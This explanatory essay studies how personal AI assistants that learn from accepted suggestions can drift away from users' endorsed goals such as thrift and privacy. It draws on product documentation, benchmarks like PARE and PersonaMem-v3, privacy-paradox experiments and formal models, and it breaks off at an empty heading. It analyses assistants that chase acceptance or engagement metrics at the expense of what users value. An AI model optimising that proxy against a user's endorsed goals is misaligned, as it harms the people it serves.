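# Value drift when an assistant re-weights a user's goals by what the user accepts

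## What does it mean for an assistant to re-weight goals by what gets accepted?

A personal AI assistant suggests things to one person, or does things on that person's behalf, and adjusts to them over time. It has to learn much of this from behaviour, because people seldom tell software what they care about. They do accept and refuse suggestions all day, which gives the assistant easy-to-collect evidence about what to suggest next. That evidence can be lopsided, though. Someone may care about saving money or keeping personal data private and still take the quick option nearly every time. An assistant that learns only from what they accept will serve those goals less and less, even if the person never gave up either one. Value drift here means this gradual move away from the goals the person started with.

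### The loop

Take an invented user, Ana, who sets up an assistant to help with shopping, travel and subscriptions. On the first day she tells it that she values thrift, privacy and convenience, and she means all three. Over the following weeks she mostly accepts the convenient suggestions. An assistant that re-weights goals by acceptance then goes through these steps:

1. It holds Ana's goals, each with a *goal weight*: how much that goal counts when the assistant chooses what to suggest or do. The weight may be a stored number. It may also be implicit in a written profile. A paragraph that opens with "likes fast delivery" and gets to the budget in its last line has weights too, though nobody could read them off as figures.
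2. It makes a suggestion, say groceries from the expensive shop that delivers within the hour.
3. Ana responds, and the assistant logs an *acceptance signal*, which is any behaviour it treats as approval or refusal of a suggestion: a click, a purchase, a thumbs-up, a dismissal, a skip.
4. It raises the weight of goals that accepted suggestions served and lowers the weight of goals that refused suggestions served.
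5. It suggests again, using the new weights.

The last step closes a *feedback loop*: Ana's choices set what the assistant shows her, and what it shows her sets her next choices. The link between the two is *exposure*, meaning how often the assistant shows suggestions that serve a given goal at all. When the weight on thrift falls, Ana sees fewer cheap options and so has fewer chances to accept one. By the spring, a low count of thrifty acceptances partly reflects what the assistant chose to show in the winter. (How fast the weight shrinks, and whether it can recover, depends on the arithmetic of the update.)

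None of these steps requires a bug or bad intent. A good shopkeeper does much the same with a regular customer, and most customers appreciate it.

Ana has given the assistant two kinds of evidence. Her opening declaration is a *stated preference*, which a person reports when asked. Her pattern of acceptances supports a *revealed preference*, which an observer infers from what someone chooses. The two disagree about thrift, and neither automatically takes priority, since a person may say something because it sounds respectable or choose something because they are tired or the options are poor. Value drift concerns *endorsed goals*, a more demanding notion than either. An endorsed goal is one that a person affirms when calm, informed and asked to consider it, whether or not they often act on it. Thrift is an endorsed goal of Ana's if, on a quiet Sunday with last month's spending in front of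 her, she would still say it matters. A preference she stated by ticking a box in a hurry at set-up might not pass that test.

### A drifting record and a changing person

Suppose that by March the assistant gives thrift half as much weight as it did before. This could have happened because Ana changed, or even though she didn't.

The first possibility is *record drift*, in which the assistant's picture of the user's goals moves away from what the user endorses, while the user has not changed. Ana has been working late and ordering from the fast shop, so her profile now describes her as someone who doesn't look at prices. But on that quiet Sunday she would give the same answer she would have given in January.

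*User change* means that the person's own preferences or values change, for whatever reason. In January, Ana refused to let any app see her location. A year later she has tried a few services that work better with it on, and when a friend asks her to think about it properly, she says she no longer minds. Her profile now accurately gives privacy less weight. It would still be user change if the cause had been a pay rise, a persuasive article or the assistant's own suggestions. An *adaptive preference* is a type of user change in which someone forms or changes a preference in response to the options they have, typically by ceasing to want what is out of reach. If the assistant had stopped offering private alternatives and Ana had then stopped wanting them, her new indifference might be an adaptive preference.

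Record drift and user change require separate evidence. A log in which the weight on thrift falls shows only that the record changed. To establish record drift, a researcher also needs a separate measurement showing that what Ana endorses stayed the same. To establish user change, the researcher needs to measure what Ana endorses before and after, and can't use the profile to do it because the profile's accuracy is in doubt. So a study showing that a video feed ranks against its users' stated wishes leaves open whether the feed changed anybody. If a study instead shows that people's opinions changed after a month on a feed, the feed's record of those people may or may not have ever been accurate.

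Drift in the profile and drift in Ana's values can also hide each other. If the profile drifts first and Ana's values then follow it, an auditor who compares the profile with her present answers will find it accurate.

### How close products come

The mass-market product most like Ana's assistant was probably ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI launched for Pro subscribers in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), the feature did research overnight, drawing on the user's memory, chat history and direct feedback, and delivered the results the next morning as a set of cards. One screenshot in the post shows a question about travel preferences, with a note that the answer "helps shape what shows up tomorrow". The user has picked one-of-a-kind experiences over family-friendly hotels and affordable options, and in the next screenshot the plan for tomorrow includes "unique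 travel ideas". A single answer changed what the user would be shown the next day, although the user was replying to a question and had not accepted or refused anything.

According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse*, the feature chose topics using ChatGPT's memories of the user, thumbs up or down on cards, direct requests about what to cover, connected apps such as a calendar, and news. Acceptance signals and stated preferences therefore both influenced the selection. OpenAI also stated a goal of balancing personalisation with discovery, which would counter a narrowing loop to some degree. Pulse no longer exists. In an entry for 17 June 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) gave users 14 more days of access and pointed them to scheduled tasks, where they can ask for a daily briefing based on their interests and past chats. In August, OpenAI introduced another form of unprompted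 suggestion for some paying users, shown on the homepage and based on their conversation history and connected tools.

ChatGPT's memory is closer to the part of the loop that holds the weights. In October 2025 OpenAI began ranking saved memories automatically, partly by how recent a detail is and how often the user talks about the topic. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is smarter now that it's learned to forget* gives the example of a sourdough starter, which moves down the list if the user hasn't mentioned it since June. Here the weight falls because the user stopped mentioning something, not because the user declined suggestions about it, but a goal that Ana stated once and never discussed again could lose weight in both ways.

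OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, in use since June 2026, that learns from many conversations and rewrites what ChatGPT remembers without waiting for the user to ask. OpenAI wants it to carry useful context forward, follow preferences and constraints, and stay current. For example, being vegetarian should keep shaping meal suggestions indefinitely, while a planned trip to Singapore should become a past trip once it is over. If Ana mentioned her budget in January and has since talked only about fast delivery, the process could keep the budget as a lasting constraint, like vegetarianism, or treat it as out of date, like the trip. OpenAI does not explain how the process distinguishes the two. Users can view and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit less relevant details, so Ana could not infer from a missing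 line that her budget no longer influenced the suggestions.

Meta released Muse, a personal agent, on 8 September 2026. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta designed it to be more proactive and longer-running than a typical chatbot. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes an agent that learns from conversations, reflects on what matters to the person, makes suggestions unprompted and turns a goal the person shares into a plan that it advances by itself. Users can tell it to forget things. Meta also advertises that Muse can act on something a person mentioned only once, which is evidence against the worry about disuse. OpenAI's rival agents, called dots, followed on 29 September. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse* that the user gives a dot a goal and sets boundaries for what it may do alone, and that it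 works in the background and gets in touch when it needs attention. Because the goal is explicit from the start, it should be harder to lose, at least while the task lasts.

In these documents, the two companies disclose the inputs, aims and controls, but not how the systems weigh one goal against another. Neither company states that a goal loses weight when the user declines suggestions that serve it. The closest features are Pulse's thumbs-down and the ranking of memories by recency and frequency, and both concern topics rather than goals. These products could fit the loop in Ana's story because they have the parts for it (a profile that updates itself, unprompted suggestions and a channel for feedback), but the documents don't establish that any of them runs it.

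### The rule in research

Researchers who build and test assistants do write their rules down. Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, introduce PARE, a simulated phone on which one language model plays the user and another plays the assistant. The user has goals that the assistant isn't told. The assistant watches what the user does, proposes a plan when it sees an opening, and carries the plan out if the user accepts. Nathani and colleagues define the aim of such an agent as maximising two quantities together, the plan acceptance rate and the goal success rate:

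$$R_{\text{Accept}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}_A|} \sum_{p_i \in \mathcal{P}_A} \text{ACCEPT}_U(p_i, \mathcal{G}_U)$$

$$R_{\text{Succeed}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}_U|} \sum_{g_i \in \mathcal{G}_U} \text{SUCCEED}(g_i, \mathcal{A}_U \cup \mathcal{A}_A, \mathcal{S}_{\text{final}})$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_A$ is the set of plans the agent proposed and $\mathcal{G}_U$ is the set of the user's goals. ACCEPT equals 1 if the user believes the plan will help with at least one goal, and 0 otherwise. SUCCEED equals 1 if the combined actions of user and agent, $\mathcal{A}_U \cup \mathcal{A}_A$, fulfill the goal by the final state $\mathcal{S}_{\text{final}}$.

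In Ana's case, the two terms treat a neglected goal differently. Suppose the agent makes ten proposals, five fast and five cheap, and she accepts four of the fast ones and one of the cheap ones. Its acceptance rate is 5/10, or 0.5. If it stops proposing cheap options and nothing else changes, the rate rises to 4/5, or 0.8, even though the agent now does less for her. The success term gives every goal an equal share, however seldom the user acts on it, so with three goals on the list, leaving thrift unfulfilled loses the agent a third of the total. However, the success term protects thrift only if someone has put it on the list. PARE's scenarios come with success criteria written in advance, but a deployed assistant has plenty of acceptances to learn from and no such criteria.

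In the results, acceptance and task success diverged even on small errands. Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, got 63.7% of its proposals accepted but succeeded at only 18.5% of its tasks, mostly because it made mistakes carrying out plans the user had approved. A lack of acceptance is also a poor sign of refusal. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet played the assistant, the simulated user rejected 7.8% of its proposals outright and set aside another 17.8% to find out more. An assistant that logged both as refusals would overstate the user's dislike by a factor of about three.

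None of this demonstrates drift. PARE's 143 tasks are errands such as adding soap to a shopping list, each run lasts at most ten turns, and the users are simulated. PARE is relevant because Nathani and colleagues suggest that both measures could serve as rewards for training proactive agents. An agent trained that way would have a constant incentive to propose what people accept.

A second project, *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), is relevant to how a goal first enters the record. It is a benchmark for assistants that work across social media, chatbots and a calendar, and it uses more than a million engagement events from 200 users over 30 days. To protect privacy, each "user" is a blend resampled from about ten real people with similar interests. Only about 5% of the events are explicit, such as likes, comments or follows, while nearly 64% are skips.

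To turn that log into profiles, Jiang and colleagues had a language model propose several possible preferences behind each event, then discarded those without enough support. Each explicit event that fits a preference adds one point, and each implicit event, such as a lingering view, adds half a point. A long-term preference enters the profile only if it reaches 20 points on explicit evidence or 50 on implicit evidence, while a short-term intent, such as planning a trip, requires 3 points. Contradictory behaviour weakens the support for a preference. A single skip is ignored, since the person may have been busy, but a strong run of similar skips in a short window can become an explicit dislike.

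The thresholds are strict for good reason, since the model deliberately over-generates guesses and a lax filter would fill the profiles with invented people. But to pass, thrift would need twenty explicit acts in 30 days, or two every three days. The average user in the data produces somewhat over 4,000 events, of which 5%, or about 200, are explicit, so thrift would have to account for roughly a tenth of everything Ana explicitly does. On implicit evidence alone, at half a point each, it would need a hundred events. Convenience passes easily because she orders something most days, whereas thrift shows up a few times a year, when she renews her insurance or cancels a subscription. Privacy is even less likely to pass, because she mostly practises it by not doing things, and an engagement log has hardly any rows for the post she didn't write or the account she didn't link. If she also scrolls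 past a dozen budgeting videos in a bad week, the rule could record a dislike, and dislikes require less initial confidence than likes do (0.55 against 0.75). Her declaration on the first day couldn't make up the difference, because the underlying data contain no self-descriptions.

A preference can also fade after an assistant has stored it. Jiang and colleagues traced 1,554 interests over the month and classed 77% as reinforced, 8% as emerging, 13% as diminishing and about 1% as short bursts. They recommend that an assistant give diminishing interests less weight, and when scoring assistants they mark down answers that rely on an expired interest. Mem0, a commercial memory system, relied on expired interests in 51.4% of cases, against 25.7% for the best set-up.

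These are mostly tastes in content, and the thresholds hardly amount to a theory of anybody's values. The benchmark also tests whether assistants respect what users say. When a user tells the feed to show less of a topic, Jiang and colleagues check whether the assistant still follows the instruction a day, three days and a week later, and the assistants score between 72% and 78%. But the expired interests that the assistants got wrong included car shipping, cruise planning and Spanish practice. People stop needing the first two once the car arrives or the cruise ends. Someone who stops looking at Spanish lessons may have lost interest, or may still fully intend to learn Spanish, and the log looks the same in both cases.

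## Does rarely acting on a goal show that a person does not hold it?

Suppose that, over a year, only one in twenty of the suggestions Ana accepted served thrift. She may like the idea of being thrifty more than she likes saving money. That reading is defensible, because people know which survey answers sound good and can give them without spending anything, while a buyer spends money and so has some reason to mean it. Surveys also tend to ask about one goal at a time, and nearly anyone will agree that saving matters when they aren't reminded what they would have to give up for it. Solove, in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), calls the privacy version of this the "behavior valuation argument". On this view, behaviour is the best measure of how much people value privacy, and since they trade it away for very little, they must value it very little.

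There is also an argument from respect. If Ana has turned down the budget supermarket forty times, a company that keeps pushing it on her is putting its own theory of what she wants above her decisions.

Even if choices reliably reveal preferences, how often someone makes a choice is a poor measure of how much a goal matters to them. A choice shows only how someone ranks the available options at their current prices. Suppose the fast shop costs $3 more and saves forty minutes, and Ana picks it ten times out of ten. She might refuse it at $5. Her choices show that forty minutes are worth more than $3 to her, which is compatible with caring a good deal about money. An economist would vary the price until she switched. An assistant that only counts acceptances would record ten for convenience and none for thrift, and it would record the same for a spendthrift. The evidence on thrift and privacy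 bears on the harder question of whether choices do reliably reveal preferences.

### Plans to save

Psychologists have tested whether intentions affect behaviour by changing what people intend and then measuring what they do. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, pooled 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36. Rhodes and Dickau (2012) found a proportionally smaller effect for exercise, where a rise of 0.45 in intention produced a change of only 0.15 in activity. Intentions therefore do cause behaviour, which counts against dismissing them as noise, but behaviour changed only a little over half as much as intentions in the pooled experiments and a third as much for exercise.

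There is a similar gap between what people intend and what they do when saving for retirement. *Defined Contribution Pensions* (Choi, Laibson, Madrian and Metrick, 2002) compared what employees said about their saving with their pension records. Out of every 100 employees, 68 said they saved too little, 24 planned to raise their contributions soon, and 3 of those 24 did.

One explanation is present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. The standard formula for it has two discount factors:

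$$U_t = u_t + \beta \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \delta^k u_{t+k}$$

Here $u_t$ is satisfaction in period $t$, and $\delta$ is ordinary patience, which reduces the weight on each later period a little more than on the one before. When the extra factor $\beta$ is below 1, it reduces the weight on every future period by the same proportion.

Suppose a fast order gives Ana 10 units of satisfaction at once, while a cheap order leaves her with money worth 12 units next month. Set $\beta = 0.7$ and $\delta = 1$. On Sunday, when she plans Wednesday's shopping, both rewards are in the future, so she compares 7 with 8.4 and plans the cheap order. On Wednesday she compares 10 with 8.4 and places the fast order. She can repeat this every week for a year.

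Now take Ben, who has no present bias ($\beta = 1$) and to whom the saved money is worth only 8.4. On Wednesday he also compares 10 with 8.4 and orders from the fast shop. His log and Ana's are identical. They differ on Sunday, when Ben plans the fast order and Ana plans the cheap one, so a choice made ahead of time contains information that a year of Wednesdays doesn't. (Savings commitment schemes, which let people lock money away in advance, exist for people like Ana.)

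A change of mind between Sunday and Wednesday may have a cause other than temptation. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) explains how a rational person can produce the same reversal. If a later reward might never arrive, and the person doesn't know how large that risk is, it makes sense to be impatient when one option is available now and more patient when both are months away. The two explanations predict different wishes, because someone who fears temptation wants to restrict their later choices, while someone who lacks information wants to keep them open.

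### The privacy paradox

The gap between what people say about privacy and what they do about it is called the privacy paradox. In one experiment that Cofone reviews, nearly 90% of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy, and almost 90% agreed to give their name and address for a loyalty card. Susan Athey, an economist at Stanford, told Stanford News (2017) that people don't seem willing to take "expensive actions or even very small actions" to preserve their privacy.

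In *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2018) studied a project that offered Bitcoin to MIT students, about 3,100 of whom appear in the main analyses. They first surveyed the students' privacy preferences, then ran three randomised tests during sign-up. In the first test, they asked for the email addresses of each student's closest friends and offered half the students pizza in return. Without pizza, 5.3% of students protected their friends by entering only invalid addresses. With pizza, the share was 54% lower. Students who had expressed strong privacy preferences responded to the pizza about as much as everyone else.

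The second test varied the order in which students saw the digital wallets they could choose from. The wallets differed in how much they exposed transactions to the public, to an intermediary company and to the government.

| Privacy from | Share choosing the most private wallet when it came first | Change when it did not come first |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 78% | −13 points |
| An intermediary | 29% | −13 points |
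| The government | 12% | −4 points |

In the third test, some students read reassuring text about encryption that was irrelevant to their choice. They became less likely to take steps against surveillance, but the effects were small and statistically weak.

The pizza result favours the sceptic about talk. It is a slightly odd test of Ana's kind of goal, since the students were giving away other people's privacy, but it suggests that stated concern predicts very little when a small reward is offered. The wallet result is a problem for both sides. If scrolling past one entry makes nearly half of the students who would have picked the wallet that is most private against intermediaries pick another, their choices can't precisely measure how much they value privacy either. Observers who saw different orderings would infer different preferences from those choices. An assistant is in a worse position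 than these observers because it chooses the order itself.

Prices for privacy are just as unstable. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, whose experiment Cofone also reviews, found that people wanted over five times as much money to make private information public as they would pay to keep it private. For other goods, the typical ratio is about three. So the value a company infers depends heavily on whether people start out with privacy or have to buy it.

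Critics of the privacy paradox say that people may fail to protect their privacy for reasons other than indifference. One reason is that protection takes too much work. Solove argues that managing one's privacy is a vast and never-ending project that "does not scale", so a person who skips it may care about privacy but lack the time. Another reason is resignation, since someone who thinks their data have already gone has no reason to refuse a discount. *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015) found that 58% of the Americans surveyed both wanted control over what marketers learn about them and had come to accept that they had little.

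Cofone's own explanation is uncertainty, which he tested on 357 people. Each could choose a $7 Starbucks voucher and have their name and favourite drink published on a website, choose a $5 voucher and stay private, or decide a week later with more information about the website. Waiting took $1 off either voucher in one group, and deciding at once took $1 off in another. People should pay to commit to privacy early if temptation drives disclosure, and pay to wait if uncertainty does.

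In the group where waiting cost a dollar, 14.4% (17 people) waited anyway. In the group where deciding early cost a dollar, 10% (12 people) paid to lock in the private voucher. These numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion. Cofone puts more weight on the rise in the share who waited, from 22% in the control group to 61% when deciding early cost a dollar. But waiting also left those people a dollar better off, and many of them may have waited just for the dollar. The experiment makes it plausible that uncertainty is part of the explanation, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

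How much an assistant could help depends on why the person rarely acts on the goal. If Ana shares her location because the private setting is five menus deep, making the setting easier to reach would reveal a preference that the log doesn't show. Giving her more information might not be enough, since Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) report in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* that extra information about the trade-offs did not make students any less likely to go against their own stated preferences. But if someone ignores an easy, visible and free private option for a year, the sceptic's view that they do not hold the goal becomes much more convincing. When acting on a goal is easy, rarely doing so is good evidence that a person does not hold it, but acting on thrift or privacy is often not easy.

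### Goals served by doing nothing

Ana often serves both goals by not buying or not sharing, which leaves few entries in her log, so the log can greatly undercount how often she acts on them. Suppose that over thirty evenings she cooks whatever is in the cupboard on twenty, accepts a suggestion from the fast shop on eight and accepts one from the cheap shop on two. The log contains ten acceptances, two of them thrifty, so thrift gets 20%. But she did the thrifty thing on twenty-two of the thirty evenings, or 73%.

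Standing decisions make the imbalance worse. If Ana refuses once to share her location with an app and it stays private for three years, her refusal counts as one event in the log, the same as a single dinner from the fast shop.

Counting every evening without a purchase as thrift wouldn't work either, because there are too many possible reasons for not buying something. Ana may have been away or had the flu, and even someone who never thinks about money spends nothing on some nights. If the assistant made a suggestion and she ignored it, the log shows a dismissal, but she may have been saving money, disliked the shop or never seen the message.

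Researchers avoid this problem by turning the omission into an explicit choice. In Cofone's control group, 25% took the $5 voucher straight away, giving up $2 to keep a coffee order private. An ordinary log would have recorded the same people as users who didn't sign up for a promotion, if it recorded them at all.

### When more engagement means less value

Even with plenty of evidence, a learner can draw the wrong conclusion. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows this with a mathematical model. The paper compares a platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, even though the guest hopes somebody will take it away.

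In the model, a user goes through a stream of items and has two decision-making systems. System 2 is reflective: it decides whether to visit the platform at all, and it looks ahead. System 1 is impulsive and faster. If an item appeals to system 1, the user goes on to the next one before system 2 has a say. Four quantities describe the situation:

- $\bar{v}$ is the average value of an item to system 2, while it still wants more.
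- $W$ is what the user could have got from spending the same time elsewhere.
- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- $p$ is the chance that an item hooks system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. For an average of $1/(1-q)$ items system 2 is still interested, and gains $\bar{v} - W$ from each. Then system 2 is done, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook system 1. That takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each of them costs $W$ and gives nothing back. If the user visits at all, the expected length of the visit, $T$, and its expected value to system 2, $S$, are

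$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar{v} - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Moreishness therefore raises the first quantity and lowers the second. With $\bar{v} = 2$ and $W = 1$, the numbers come out like this:

| Content | $p$ | $q$ | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
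| More moreish still | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as the user will stand | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same visit length. A platform that measures only how long people stay can't tell them apart, although one visit is worth 10 to the user and the other is worth nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the setting with the longest visits always leaves the user with zero value. If the platform increased moreishness any further, system 2 would stop visiting, so the platform sees engagement climb steadily until the user deletes the account.

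The platform in the model goes wrong even though it is meant to make its users happy, because it assumes that people do what they want. Increasing moreishness can raise value for a while before lowering it, if the more moreish items are also better.

The model describes media feeds, whereas Ana's shopping assistant suggests purchases that have prices, and she can return some of them. But step 4 of the assistant's loop relies on the same assumption as the platform. If a one-tap order appeals to system 1, a rising acceptance rate may mean that the suggestions got better or that they got harder to refuse. The model also relies on a judgement that can't be derived mathematically. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. They say so openly, and many people would agree, but someone could argue that Ana's enjoyment of the takeaway reflects her actual preferences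 as much as her regret does.

### Why more data does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no record, however long, can decide between the two Anas. They imagine an observer who already knows a person's whole policy $\pi$, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, and wants to split it into two parts. The reward function $R$ states what the person wants, and the planner $p$ turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. (This $p$ is unrelated to moreishness.) A pair fits the evidence if $p(R) = \pi$.

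For any behaviour and any reward function whatsoever, some planner makes them fit. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that outputs $\pi$ no matter what the person wants. In Ana's case, at least four stories fit a lifetime of fast orders perfectly:

- She wants convenience and is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants thrift and reliably fails to act on it.
- She wants nothing, and ordering is just what she does.
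- She hates convenience and always picks the option she likes least.

The last two are silly, and the natural response is to prefer the simplest story. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward together. By that measure the silly stories are about as simple as any story can be. And if a sensible story fits, so does its mirror image, in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans exactly backwards, and the mirror image is hardly any longer. Sensible stories are probably longer than the silly ones, because they have to spell out human bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. (That last step is an argument and not a proof, and the results depend on choosing a reasonable programming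 language.)

One very simple explanation of a person's behavior is that whatever they do has a reward of 1, everything else has a reward of 0, and they always choose the highest immediate reward. This clearly resembles how an assistant would learn a user's goals from what the user accepts.

People do guess each other's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what humans are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and which nobody could have derived from behaviour alone. An assistant needs some as well. Researchers have proposed several:

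- **Random mistakes.** The most common assumption is that people choose better options more often, with errors scattered at random. It fails when errors are systematic. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the example of a system that infers that people "prefer" to click on clickbait. Such systems, the paper argues, learn a person's current state of mind, with biases and passing wants mixed in.
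- **A known bias.** A designer can assume that people are present-biased and estimate the bias and the preferences together. This narrows the possibilities but may not leave only one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the general difficulty: choices depend jointly on patience, rewards and beliefs about what will happen, and without further restrictions many combinations produce the same choices. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies how much ambiguity remains for people whose discounting resembles Ana's.
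- **Sensible use of limited effort.** *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests treating many apparent biases as reasonable ways to save time and thought. Ana's habit of reordering from the same shop would then be a way of avoiding a tiresome comparison, and would reveal little about how she values money. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea and thought it extremely difficult to carry out.

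The definition of an endorsed goal also contains a normative assumption, that what Ana affirms when calm and informed has a special claim to be what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann provide an objection to this assumption. People's judgements about their own values shift with things as trivial as the order of the questions, so Ana's answer on a quiet Sunday may depend partly on how someone asked her. That is a reason to ask her more than once and in different ways, but it doesn't favour the acceptance log, which rests on a less plausible assumption.

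An assistant might also experiment instead of only watching. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model a user who learns by trial and error which options are good but has a biased perception of the results. Suppose the user overlooks a fifth of all good results. An option that works half the time then seems to work 40% of the time, and the user behaves exactly like an unbiased person for whom it really works 40% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based only on the user's actions can tell these two people apart better than a coin toss.

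Confirmation bias is different, because it depends on what the user already believes. An observer can test for it by making a favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a strongly biased one explains the failures away and carries on. Few people would want an assistant to ruin ten grocery deliveries to learn this about them, though Biechy and colleagues also describe a milder version that doesn't override the user's choices. The test detects confirmation bias but not temptation, so for Ana's problem, offering her Wednesday's choice on Sunday would be easier and more informative.

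### Can users correct the record through their choices?

If Ana knows that the assistant learns from her, she could occasionally refuse the fast shop just to influence what it learns. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, analyzes when this would be worthwhile. The model has a tempting item $a$, which holds people's attention for longer, and an item $b$, which is better for users like Ana. The algorithm is designed to increase engagement. System 2 determines whether a user engages with an item, and system 1 determines for how long. By refusing $a$, users show the algorithm what type of user they are, but they lose whatever $a$ would have given them in the meantime.

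When enough other users really do prefer $a$, so that the algorithm shows it by default, refusing it pays only for someone who looks far enough ahead. Write $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ for the rewards of the two items. The user's horizon, in rounds of interaction, has to exceed

$$\frac{r(b)}{r(b) - r(a)}$$

If $b$ is worth 10, the threshold is looking two rounds ahead when $a$ is worth 5, ten rounds when $a$ is worth 9, and twenty when $a$ is worth 9.5. A user with a shorter horizon does best by engaging with $a$ every time, so the algorithm never receives evidence that they prefer $b$.

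Thrift is especially vulnerable to this. On any one evening, the cheap order is only slightly better for Ana than the fast one, and the benefit comes from choosing it two hundred times. The smaller the daily difference, the further ahead she has to look to justify the cheap order, and present bias makes her look less far ahead. The problem may be even worse than in the model, where the reflective system decides whether to engage, because accepting a one-tap order can itself be impulsive.

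It helps if users can press a button, at a small loss to themselves, to tell the algorithm they would rather not see this kind of thing. Suppose $r(b) = 10$ and $r(a) = 9$, the tempting item holds attention twice as long, and pressing the button lowers the user's reward by 0.5. The required horizon falls from ten rounds to six, because Ana no longer has to give up her dinner to make her point. Shirali assumes that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm can work out their strategies, so the direction of the change matters more than the exact figures.

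People do seem to behave this way when they know a system is learning from them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it. The songs were chosen at random whatever participants did, and only the instructions differed. Participants told that the system paid more attention to likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average in a short session, compared with 6.4 for those told that it paid more attention to listening time. Separately, participants who expected personal recommendations at the end gave 3.6 more ratings than those who thought the study was about the public's taste, and they skipped more songs within the first few seconds.

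Some of the first difference could come from people doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. This is less likely to explain the second difference, because those instructions gave no hint about which behaviour counted. In a survey afterwards, about 47% described doing something similar on their own accounts, though Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT sort the answers and its results varied a lot between runs. Some participants said they avoided liking songs they enjoyed so that they wouldn't get too many of the same kind. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, to get more punk.

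So people may accept a suggestion because they want it or to influence what the algorithm suggests next, and the log doesn't record which. If Ana learns how her assistant works, she may start accepting an occasional cheap order she doesn't need so that it keeps suggesting cheap ones. The assistant would then give thrift more weight for her than for an equally thrifty neighbour who has never wondered where the suggestions come from. Cen and colleagues did not test whether responding strategically gets people better recommendations.

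## How does learning from acceptance shrink a goal's weight?

Suppose Ana accepts whatever appeals to her at the time, without trying to steer her assistant. How thrift's weight changes then depends on how the assistant turns acceptances into weights. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't describe any product.

Take two of Ana's goals, thrift and convenience, and give each half of the total weight. She accepts 20% of the thrifty suggestions she sees and 60% of the convenient ones. Asked on a quiet Sunday, she would say that the two matter equally, and for now assume that this never changes. Here are three rules the assistant might follow:

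1. The *compounding rule* multiplies each goal's weight, every round, by a factor that grows with its acceptance rate.
2. The *counting rule* sets each goal's weight to the number of acceptances so far, and shows suggestions in proportion to the weights.
3. The *corrected rule* makes each goal's weight proportional to its acceptance rate, after allowing for how often the assistant showed suggestions of that kind.

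All three are reasonable ways to write step 4 of the loop. After about a year, thrift's weight is almost zero under the first, 4% under the second and 25% under the third.

### The compounding rule

Each round, the assistant multiplies each weight by exp(0.1 × acceptance rate) and then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The factor is about 1.020 for thrift and 1.062 for convenience. Because of the rescaling, only the ratio of the weights matters, and after $t$ rounds it is

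$$\frac{w_{\text{thrift}}}{w_{\text{conv}}} = \frac{e^{0.02t}}{e^{0.06t}} = e^{-0.04t}$$

The ratio halves about every 17 rounds. Thrift's weight falls to 12% of the total after 50 rounds and to 2% after 100. If a round is a day and Ana starts in January, it reaches those levels in late February and mid-April.

Thrift's weight keeps shrinking because the penalty compounds. Ana's acceptance rates stay the same, but the assistant penalises thrift again every day for the same 40-point gap. Any gap would be enough. If she accepted 59% of thrifty suggestions and 60% of convenient ones, thrift's weight would still fall to 2%, though it would take 4,000 rounds. The decline doesn't depend on exposure, and would happen even if Ana always saw equal numbers of both kinds.

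Computer scientists use rules of this type to find the best of several options, and if acceptance were all that mattered, putting all the weight on convenience would be correct. But Ana wants some thrift as well. Thrift's weight would stop falling if the assistant set a minimum weight or gradually discounted old evidence. For example, if 5% of the accumulated difference (measured in logarithms) faded each round, thrift would level off at about 31%.

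### The counting rule

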